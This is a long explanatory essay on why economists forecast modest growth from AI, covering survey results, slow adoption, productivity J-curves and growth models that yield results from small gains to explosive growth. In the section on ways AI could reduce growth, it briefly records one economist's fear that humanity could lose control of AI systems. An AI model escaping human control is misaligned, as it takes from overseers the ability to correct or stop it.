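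The most serious objection concerns the forecasts for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) is a reply from a participant in the study who is a superforecaster, meaning someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Answering equivalent questions in another survey, he gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and the moderate one 48%, and predicted US growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. Under both scenarios, he expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s. A difference of a couple of years in when this happened had little effect on what he expected for 2050.

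Bayesian Investor is an outlier, but his case shows how the method can misclassify people. He forecasts only slightly different growth under moderate and rapid AI progress, so the decomposition would attribute most of his disagreement with other forecasters to economics. Much of it is about what machines will be able to do in the 2030s. He accepts that views on how fast AI spreads could explain most of his disagreement about 2030, and objects mainly to extending the conclusion to later decades.

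This weakens the most striking number in the decomposition, the 39.7% for participation in 2050. About 32 points of it come from the combined slow and moderate case. An economist who assumes moderate progress to 2030 may expect AI to stall afterwards or to surpass people at everything by 2040, and these two assumptions have very different implications for work. The 2030 growth result is much less affected, since its forecast period ends at about the date the scenarios describe.

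### Where the speed of adoption belongs

Part of the dispute is about which questions count as AI and which as economics. Karger and colleagues count the speed of adoption as economics, as does Cunningham, who considers it a secondary question. The Carnegie Endowment's (2026) review of the jobs debate treats AI progress and barriers to adoption as one dispute and the strength of job creation as another. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* begins with the question of which jobs AI can automate, which depends on both AI's capabilities and what firms find worthwhile.

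Bayesian Investor argues that the questions about AI and about economics cannot be separated over long periods. Studies of diffusion look at how existing firms, run by people, adopt a new tool. Sufficiently capable AI could staff new companies that compete with those firms, so adoption would no longer have to wait for them to reorganise. He suspects that most respondents did not consider how AI in the rapid scenario would change how fast it is adopted.

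An economist could reply that a company staffed by AI would still need customers, permits, electricity and machinery. But if two economists disagree about whether such companies could take over a market within five years, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about AI or about economics. A survey could better separate the two by describing AI's abilities in both 2030 and 2050, with software and robotics listed separately, and by asking respondents how much of the economy would be using those abilities.

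## The reasons economists give for expecting modest effects

The average economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. Yet the median growth forecast was 2.5%, close to the recent average. Respondents' written explanations of their forecasts are the best available evidence of how economists reconcile the AI progress they expect with such modest growth.

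### How the researchers coded the explanations

Karger and colleagues used a language model to extract the main reasons from the explanations, then checked and adjusted the list by hand. A second model tagged every mention of each reason so they could compare how often different groups raised it. For growth and work, they report the most common reasons without counts, so a reason in this table could come from half the economists or far fewer.

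| Forecast | Themes economists raised most often |
|---|---|
| GDP growth | AI-driven productivity and automation; historical growth; delays in adoption and reorganisation; economic and political headwinds; extreme outcomes under rapid progress; limits on the size of the workforce |
| TFP growth | Historical trends; the link with labour productivity; heavy investment in AI infrastructure; delays in adoption; how many industries AI can automate |
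| Labour force participation | Jobs lost to AI; moves into other work; demographic change; past participation rates |

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as a reason why very capable AI might bring only modest growth. The number of mentions doesn't show how much a reason affected anyone's forecast. The researchers offered $500 prizes for the best explanations, which may have encouraged people to list every consideration. The economists described below come from a published selection that a language model had ranked highly for argument and evidence, so they are probably more thorough than most.

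Economists were less likely than superforecasters or people in the AI industry to mention diminishing returns from AI when explaining their TFP forecasts. Their caution seems to come less from expecting the technology to disappoint than from what they expect to happen once it works.

### Why adoption takes time

Electricity reached factories decades before it did much for their productivity. Commercial power stations opened in New York and London in 1882. The economic historian Paul David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not supply half until about 1920.

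Much of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners packed machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, and had to keep the whole system turning even when only a few machines were in use. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, with machines in the order that materials passed through them. That usually meant a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon one that still worked.

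Productivity rose quickly once enough factories had reorganised. David found that TFP growth in US manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in 1919–29 than in the decade before, and that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the increase.

The surveyed economists also compared AI to cars and personal computers. Cars needed paved roads and filling stations. Personal computers went on sale in the 1970s, but the productivity boom associated with information technology came only in the late 1990s. A firm that adopts AI similarly has to put its records in order, redesign jobs, retrain staff, and decide who checks the AI's work and who is liable for its mistakes.

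This preparation can make measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. If sales fall by 10% with the same number of staff, measured productivity also falls by 10%. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but national accounts mostly do not count them as output. Once the procedures are ready, the ten return to serving customers, and the firm sells 30% more than it originally did. Measured productivity rises by 44%, from 90% to 130% of its original level. This overstates the improvement because the earlier figure left out the value of the procedures the staff were creating.

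One surveyed economist estimated the size of the distortion, assuming that TFP growth is normally about 0.45 times labour productivity growth. The economist expected this ratio to be 0.4 until 2030 and 0.5 by 2050. If labour productivity grew by 3% a year, measured TFP growth would be 1.2% rather than 1.35% in the early years, and 1.5% later. On these figures, mismeasurement matters much less than the real delay in reorganising work.

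According to Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Under the rapid scenario, the forecasts were 24% for 2030 and 62% for 2050, a pace not much faster than the spread of electric motors between 1900 and 1920. These forecasts cover only hours that people work, so they leave out anything AI does by itself.

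But a delay only postpones gains, so if it were the whole explanation, forecast growth should be far higher by the late 2040s. Yet the median forecast under the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% for 2030 to 3.5% for 2050. Some economists may expect the boom to be over by then. One expected most of AI's effect on the level of output to occur within 25 years, just as earlier general-purpose technologies had most of their effect over two to four decades. Another pointed out that growth in 2045–50 would be much lower if industries had already adopted the technology by 2045.

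The survey cannot detect a boom of that kind, because its growth questions cover only 2025–29 and 2045–49. An economist who expected 8% growth throughout the 2030s could still forecast modest growth in both periods. Karger and colleagues use the forecasts to project US output in 2050, but they assume that growth changes in a straight line between the two periods, so their projections would miss the boom too.

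There is also good reason to doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did. Part of the delay after 1882 came from waiting for electricity to become cheap and motors to improve. The survey's scenarios skip that stage because they assume AI is already as cheap and reliable as a human professional. AI might also do jobs designed for people without the firm having to reorganize first. An economist could reply that this would be like using a large electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts, which was easy to set up but only modestly useful. The benefit would depend on the price, though. If an AI worker cost a tenth of a human's salary, the savings would be large even in an office that hadn't reorganized.

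### Historical growth rates

Karger and colleagues report that some economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because they knew of no precedent. The US economy grew by an average of 4.06% a year in 1951–73, helped by a faster-growing population. The information technology boom added roughly 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. The median economist's unconditional forecasts of TFP growth are 1.2% for 2030 and 1.5% for 2050. The recent average is about 1%, so these forecasts imply an eventual gain slightly smaller than the one from the information technology boom.

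One historical argument for caution is that the US growth trend already includes the effects of electricity, cars and computers, so AI may continue that trend rather than change it. An economist who forecast 3.5% growth for 2030 reasoned this way, writing that slowing productivity and lower immigration would have reduced growth without AI.

However, the historical record covers only economies in which people did most of the work and all of the research, so it is weak evidence about an economy in which machines could do both. A forecaster in 1700 would have found no precedent for incomes rising 2% a year for two centuries either. China's economy has grown by around 10% a year for long periods, which suggests that an economy can build factories and cities at that pace, although China was largely adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere.

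Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth because the survey displayed historical data prominently. They could test this by hiding the charts from a random half of a future sample. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts, who were not all economists, tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything holding growth back. Even the more cautious economists agreed that AI could add most in research.

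### Energy, chips and construction

Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, so some economists expected physical shortages to limit growth no matter how good the software became. Growth models formalise the idea that a shortage of one input can hold back a whole economy. One economist expected little change in GDP growth by 2030 because "power plants and robots need to be built first".

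This argument is strong for 2030 but much weaker for 2050, because there will be 20 more years to build. Better chips and software also get more work out of the same electricity. The economists do not seem to regard energy as a hard limit. Their median forecast was that AI would use 4% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1% in 2024. Under the rapid scenario, the median was 7.4% in 2030 and 15% in 2050. Robots are probably the tighter constraint, since someone has to manufacture each one, whereas a data centre can run many copies of a program.

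### Ageing, immigration and trade

An economy's output is the number of workers multiplied by what each produces, so an ageing population and lower immigration reduce growth even if productivity keeps rising. The median economist expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progressed slowly. Economists also mentioned trade wars, climate change and political instability.

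Problems such as ageing and tariffs help to explain why the forecasts are low, but not why AI makes so little difference to them. The median economist forecast 2.0% growth for 2030 under slow AI progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. These problems would lower growth in both cases, so they have little effect on the 1.3-point gap. Ageing might even widen it, because AI that can replace workers is worth more in a country that is short of them.

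### Politics, regulation and demand

Governments could slow adoption through licensing, liability rules or efforts to protect jobs. One economist expected policymakers to try to maintain employment, and thought society would choose to keep people in politics, medicine and parts of teaching even if AI could do the work.

But governments can also speed up AI. Karger and colleagues asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend about $120 billion a year to accelerate AI development. About 56% of economists supported it. Their median estimate was a 15% chance that something like it would be in place by the end of 2026, the highest for any of the six policies in the survey. Regulation also restricts some work much more than other work. A hospital needs permission to let software diagnose patients, while a marketing firm can usually replace its copywriters without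 permission.

An economist who forecast only 1.5% growth for 2030 also suggested that the gains from AI may go mainly to people who spend little of their income, leaving too few buyers for the extra output. Governments and central banks can usually offset weak demand with public spending or lower interest rates, though they don't always do so. The same economist noted that GDP leaves out many uses of AI, such as free answers from a chatbot, and that cheaper services can reduce an industry's recorded value. Real GDP is supposed to remove the effect of falling prices, so the second point matters mainly where statisticians fail to measure the price declines. The point about free services is sound, but it implies that AI will benefit people more than the growth figures show.

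### Ways AI itself could reduce growth

Some economists thought rapid AI progress might lower growth by driving people out of work, causing unrest or even threatening human survival.

Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s but GDP to grow by only 3.5%. A workforce that shrinks as people leave work could explain the difference, although medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly. Participation in that scenario falls from about 59% in 2030 to 55% in 2050, which lowers workforce growth by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year.

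This argument has a tension, because people leaving work reduces output only if their work is still needed. If AI has taken over their jobs, the work still gets done. If they leave because they are rich enough not to work, GDP will be lower than it could have been, but they may well be better off.

One economist put the 10th percentile for 2050 growth under rapid AI progress at −2%, fearing that unrest would come faster than society could adapt and that consumer spending would collapse. Another put it at −100% because they saw at least a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050. Their best case was "material utopia for all", which they entered as 20% growth. A third worried that humanity could lose control of AI systems or of global stability, which could lead to outcomes such as large-scale war or biological weapons.

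These are individual views, and nobody can use them to calculate economists' average probability of catastrophe. About three-quarters of the economists put their 10th percentile for growth in 2050 at zero or higher under the rapid scenario. So most either gave economic collapse less than a 10% chance or left it out of their forecasts.

A small risk of catastrophe also cannot explain why the median forecasts are modest. If an economist's forecast for 2030 under rapid progress had a median of 3.3% and the typical spread, adding a 10% chance of total collapse would lower her median by only about 0.2 percentage points. Her average would fall far more, but the main results use medians.

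### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument about slow adoption into a general account of AI. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a capability, turning it into a useful product, and getting the product into wide use.

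Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the last of these into two stages: individuals learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change around it. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example from software, where a language model is the capability and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use AI to make simple apps. The longer-term adaptation might be extremely personalised software.

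Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a product built on it also has to be reliable, and people have to learn what to trust it with. Safety concerns slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where a mistake can kill someone and regulators want evidence that takes years to collect. Institutions can take even longer to change. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

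If this is right, economic effects will be gradual even if capabilities improve quickly. So the guide tells readers not to change their minds about the thesis when a new model is disappointing or impressive. This advice is consistent with the thesis, but it means that benchmarks can hardly test it. The relevant evidence is how quickly firms adopt AI and what happens to their output afterwards.

Radiology is a popular example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. This is evidence that adoption need not eliminate jobs, but not that adoption is slow, since the clinic adopted AI enthusiastically. The example also covers only one hospital, and none of its models could do a radiologist's whole job.

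Economists tend to be sympathetic to this account. In a commentary in *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Batabyal (2026) called the essay's case compelling. The surveyed economists use the same analogies and also emphasise organisations and regulators. They agree that large capability gains need not produce large economic effects quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the surveyed economists on how far the gains might go. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, and consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Many of the economists gave serious weight to AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030. One saw a "substantial probability" of an AI takeoff between 2030 and 2050 and forecast high growth for 2050 in every scenario. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* declines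 to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, whereas the economists had to give numerical forecasts for 2050. On jobs, its authors place themselves towards the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth therefore does not necessarily share Narayanan and Kapoor's whole position.

Their arguments about the economy and about safety are also largely separate, as they say. On safety, they argue that people can keep control of AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so may not be very hard. An economist could accept everything they say about slow adoption and still think they are much too confident about control.

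The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be true, but the reason for its popularity has no bearing on how fast AI will spread. The writer Scott Alexander had challenged the essay more directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes the slow pace of adoption and treats AI's ability to improve itself as a central question. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design would not remove them.

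### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

That answer is weakest where the obstacle is work that AI could do. Engineers spent decades learning how to lay out an electrified factory. A sufficiently capable AI could study a firm's records, redesign its procedures, write the software and train the staff, and do the same for thousands of other firms at once. Bayesian Investor argues that new firms staffed by AI could also bypass slow-moving ones. One surveyed economist expected AI to spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies because firms can use it over the internet without building much themselves.

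Other delays would shrink much less. AI could design a drug trial and write up the results in an afternoon, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. Power lines need land and permits, and legislatures may take as long as ever to decide who is liable for a machine's mistakes. Adoption would most likely be fast in software and office work and slow in hospitals, construction and government.

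Faster adoption would also raise growth only temporarily, without increasing the total gain in output. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 30%. Spread over 30 years, that gain adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth. Spread over ten years, it adds about 2.7 points a year, but the boost ends 20 years sooner.

Explosive growth of 30% a year would multiply output almost 14 times in a decade. A one-off gain of 30% could not do that, however quickly the economy adopted it. AI would have to keep creating new gains, most plausibly by speeding up research.

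## Growth models from small gains to explosive growth

The forecasts that Cunningham tabulated range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Yet they mostly draw on the same theory, in which workers and machines perform tasks and new ideas make both more productive. The forecasts differ so much because this theory gives a different kind of result once machines can do nearly all the work, including research.

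### Adding up the cost savings

The lowest forecast comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If some activity becomes cheaper, the economy's TFP rises by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. For example, if trucking makes up 3% of the economy and its costs fall by 10%, TFP rises by 0.3%. For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

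TFP gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, kept the formula and changed three of the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | Aghion and Bunel, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of it worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
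| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Extra TFP growth, percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Multiplying Acemoglu's inputs gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Aghion and Bunel use an exposure three times as high as Acemoglu's, a share worth automating 2.2 times as high and a saving 1.5 times as high. Because these changes multiply, they raise the result almost tenfold. Acemoglu's 23% for the share worth automating comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how many vision tasks US firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel point out that using this figure for the next decade assumes AI will not get cheaper. If computing costs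 keep falling by 22% a year, the same study implies about 50%.

They make a good case on prices but a weaker one on exposure. Their 60% figure comes from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires rather than its individual tasks. The figure is also a share of tasks, and they treat it as a share of GDP by assuming that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries.

Aghion and Bunel's better-known range of 0.8 to 1.3 points comes from a separate method, in which they assume that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as electricity or computers did. European productivity growth rose by 1.3 points as electricity spread in the 1920s, and US productivity growth rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom of the late 1990s. These are reasonable benchmarks, but they aren't evidence that AI's effect will be comparable to electricity's. Karger and colleagues summarise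 the paper's estimates as 0.5 to 1.3 points, without distinguishing the two methods.

Other estimates based on costs or investment are similar. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual US TFP growth. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London looked at investment in software, data and research. His central estimate, in a talk abstract published by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, is that AI will add up to one percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 in Europe.

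Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task, every firm found it worthwhile to use AI and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would give a gain of 57%, or about 4.6% a year for ten years. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is accurate only for fairly small changes, so it is a poor guide to what happens if AI does most of the work.

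The calculation also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum critique, calls this the calculation's biggest flaw and argues that even a moderate shift towards computing-heavy research could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also left research out, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. In another paper in Cunningham's table, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek included it. They assumed that AI would raise productivity by 18% over ten years and also add one percentage point to yearly growth through faster innovation. Under these assumptions, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of a third in their baseline.

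### Bottlenecks

Making half of all work free would not make an economy limitlessly rich if people still had to do the other half and the two kinds of work were poor substitutes. For example, a hospital that could get unlimited paperwork done for free would still need nurses.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, firms need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below one, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits output no matter how plentiful the other is. Above one, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

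Consider an economy with two equally important kinds of work, *a* and *b*, and an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then:

output = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/*a* + ½ × 1/*b*)

If the economy starts with one unit of each, output is 1. If AI then makes *a* free and unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output rises to 2. The people who used to do *a* can also move to *b*, which doubles the amount of *b* and raises output to 4. Further increases in *a* would add nothing.

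Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive a general formula. If *f* is the share of work that machines cannot do, σ (sigma) is the elasticity and everything else becomes free, output rises by a factor of:

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Work that only people can do | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 102 |
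| 10% | 10 | 100 | 2,154 |

The formula exaggerates the gains when few tasks remain to be automated, because no machine is free. If AI raised the amount of work done on each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

Bottlenecks also explain why growth can slow while technology keeps improving. The economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Spending therefore shifts towards the activities that improve least, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease.

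The two-task economy has the same problem. Suppose machines do *a* and get 10% more productive each year, while *b* never improves. At first *a* accounts for half of all spending, so the improvement adds five percentage points to growth. After 48 years the machines are about 100 times as productive, but their work has become so cheap that it accounts for only 9% of spending, and the same 10% improvement adds less than one point. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds this pattern in a model where AI remains a tool for people. AI's share of income first rises and then falls towards zero, because human thinking is still scarce and essential.

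### Machines that can replace workers

An economy can use its output to make more machines but not more workers, which is why growth per person in rich countries has stayed close to 2% a year. Without more people to operate the machines, each new one adds less to output than the last, so investment alone cannot keep growth going.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what happens in standard models when that difference disappears. In the simplest case, machines can do everything people can, including building more machines. Suppose a machine produces 40% of its own value each year, the economy reinvests half of that, and 5% of machines wear out. The number of machines then grows by 15% a year, and total output soon grows at about the same rate, even without new ideas. If the machines also keep improving, the growth rate keeps rising.

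Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that, in an economy investing a fifth of its output, this process could reach 30% a year if each AI able to replace an average worker cost no more than about $15,000. They estimated that such an AI would also have cost about $15,000 in 2023, assuming its software was as efficient as the human brain. That leaves no margin, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. At the upper end of the range they cite, an AI worker would cost ten times as much, and explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 prices. They expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. But their $15,000 estimate excludes robot bodies, and an industrial robot alone cost around $100,000.

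### The condition for growth to keep rising

Research advances technology, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The models that Trammell and Korinek review usually represent this with two numbers: how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and how much each advance makes the next one harder. The ratio of the first to the second is the return to research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy put it at about 0.32. At that return, research effort has to rise by about 3.1% (1/0.32) for every 1% advance in technology to keep technology growing at the same rate.

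If machines do the research, the economy can buy the extra effort. A 1% advance in technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again. How far this goes depends on the return to capital, or how much output rises when the stock of machines grows by 1%. Today output rises by about a third of a percent, because new machines still need workers. At that rate, a 1% advance in technology eventually makes the stock 1.5% larger, less than the required 3.1%, so the process fades.

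If machines also replace workers in production, the return to capital could approach 1. Land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so suppose it reaches 0.95. Then a 1% advance eventually makes the stock of machines 20% larger. This is far more than research needs to keep pace, so growth speeds up and continues to do so. Trammell and Korinek and Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same condition in different notation:

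return to research + return to capital > 1

At present the sum is about 0.32 + 0.33 = 0.65. Automating both production and research would raise it to about 0.32 + 0.95 = 1.27. Economists call the result hyperbolic growth, in which the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date. In reality, something the model leaves out would stop this growth before then.

A similar feedback loop may have operated before. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. Trammell and Korinek note that Michael Kremer used this loop to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. Data for the distant past are poor, so this history is only moderate support for the theory, but it does counter the objection that economic growth has never accelerated.

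### Automating research alone

AI companies hope to automate AI research well before anyone automates manual work such as plumbing. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research but not production would probably not cause explosive growth if the return to research stays near a third, though it could still cause a temporary boom. They estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

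The return may also be much higher in the industries that produce AI. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. If those are right, research on chips and software could keep accelerating while people still did most other work. But the estimates credit each industry's progress entirely to its own researchers, even though both industries also benefited from advances elsewhere.

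*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same test to AI research. Progress accelerates if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research labour, and slows if the supply less than doubles. The paper separates improvements that make AI cheaper to run from those that make it smarter. Only cheaper AI adds automated researchers, while smarter AI raises the limit on what they can achieve, but progress towards that limit still requires more of them.

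AI researchers also need computers to run experiments, and nobody knows how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this using data on four leading AI firms for 2014–24, too small a sample to settle the question. The results varied by model. In a version that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was close to zero, so a million more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

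Competition could weaken the effect too. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit until somebody produces a better one. If automated research makes every invention obsolete within months, fewer may be worth paying for. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. They call growth explosive if world output in some year is more than 30% above its previous peak, so a recovery from a crash does not count. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low. Tom Davidson addressed much the same question in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy and put the probability at 30%.

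They examine nine objections and rate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Likely to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Economic and military competition would undermine a lasting worldwide ban | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
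| Automation is slow | The last tasks automated bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control to use widely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research proves harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Free online services have caused only small errors so far | Unlikely |
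| People prefer human-made goods and services | Output could rise eightfold even if a quarter of tasks stayed human | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits output | The economy is nowhere near the limits | Very unlikely |

Nine objections that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth can together reduce its chance to about half. If each had a 10% chance of preventing it and they were independent, the chance that none did would be 39%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are related, which would raise that figure. For example, extremely capable AI would probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

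Some of the replies are weaker than the ratings suggest. The eightfold gain in the reply about human-made services would have to arrive within about eight years to produce growth of 30% a year, and regulation or slow adoption could easily spread it over 30 years. The paper also concedes that keeping people in charge of a quarter of tasks could plausibly prevent explosive growth if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A society that didn't trust its AI systems might well choose to keep people in charge of those tasks.

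Resource limits seem unlikely to prevent a boom from starting, but they could end it. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that only 1.5% of habitable land is built up. At 30% annual growth, however, an economy that used land no more efficiently than today would run out in under 18 years, even if it started with 100 times the land it needed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that physical capital will become the next bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential.

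### How quickly the last tasks go

Economists can be pessimistic about growth and still accept that AI can automate research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy that gradually automates both production and research. They call the tasks that remain with people "weak links", because the scarcest essential task limits total output.

They first measured how much automation had contributed to past US growth. No statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so they estimated this with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. They found that machines' productivity at a typical task had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they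 would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. The paper is marked preliminary, and its numbers have changed since an earlier version, which Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarised as predicting explosive growth after a delay of about 75 years.

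Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. This is only partly right, because Erdil and Besiroglu accept weak links too. They treat elasticities of roughly 0.45 to 0.87 as plausible, while Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. Where the elasticity falls within these ranges matters a lot, as the table of bottlenecks shows, but so does how soon machines take over the last few tasks.

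The bottleneck formula can illustrate this with an elasticity of 0.5. If machines each year take over 1% of the tasks that people still do, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely, which may be why two centuries of automation have produced such steady growth. If machines instead take over 1% of the original tasks each year, growth starts at 2% and reaches only 4% after 50 years, when half the tasks remain. Automation would look like normal technology for that half-century, even though the economy was heading for explosive growth. When a tenth of the tasks remain, the next year's growth is 23%, and when a twentieth remain, it is 56%.

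Modest growth in the early decades is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth later. This also makes the theory hard to test, since its supporters can always say that the last tasks have not yet been automated. Evidence on how well machines perform the hardest tasks would be more informative than another few years of GDP figures.

| Model | Tasks machines take over | Research automated? | Result |
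|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% within ten years | No | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% within ten years | No | 0.68 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | A slowly rising share | Gradually | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern | All, eventually | Gradually | Explosion around 2060 |
| Trammell and Korinek, production only | All production tasks | No | Growth more than ten times as fast |
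| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nearly all | Yes | Even odds of growth above 30% by 2100 |

The Trammell and Korinek row allows for scarce natural resources. If resources earn 5% of income, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technical progress. At the recent US rate of TFP growth, about 1% a year, the economy would grow 20% a year, even without automated research.

Other recent papers mostly refine these conditions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues found that a growth explosion could occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys the field, describes the conditions for an explosion from automated AI research as demanding. Jones and Tonetti present their work as part of a research agenda on AI's economic effects that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set out in 2025. They add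 measurement, since most earlier papers had shown only what was theoretically possible.

### Whether 3.5% growth fits any of the models

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, about 1.5 points above the 2% forecast for slow progress in 2030. Aghion and Bunel estimate gains of a similar size, but they assume AI that cuts labour costs by 40% on less than a third of tasks, whereas AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most tasks.

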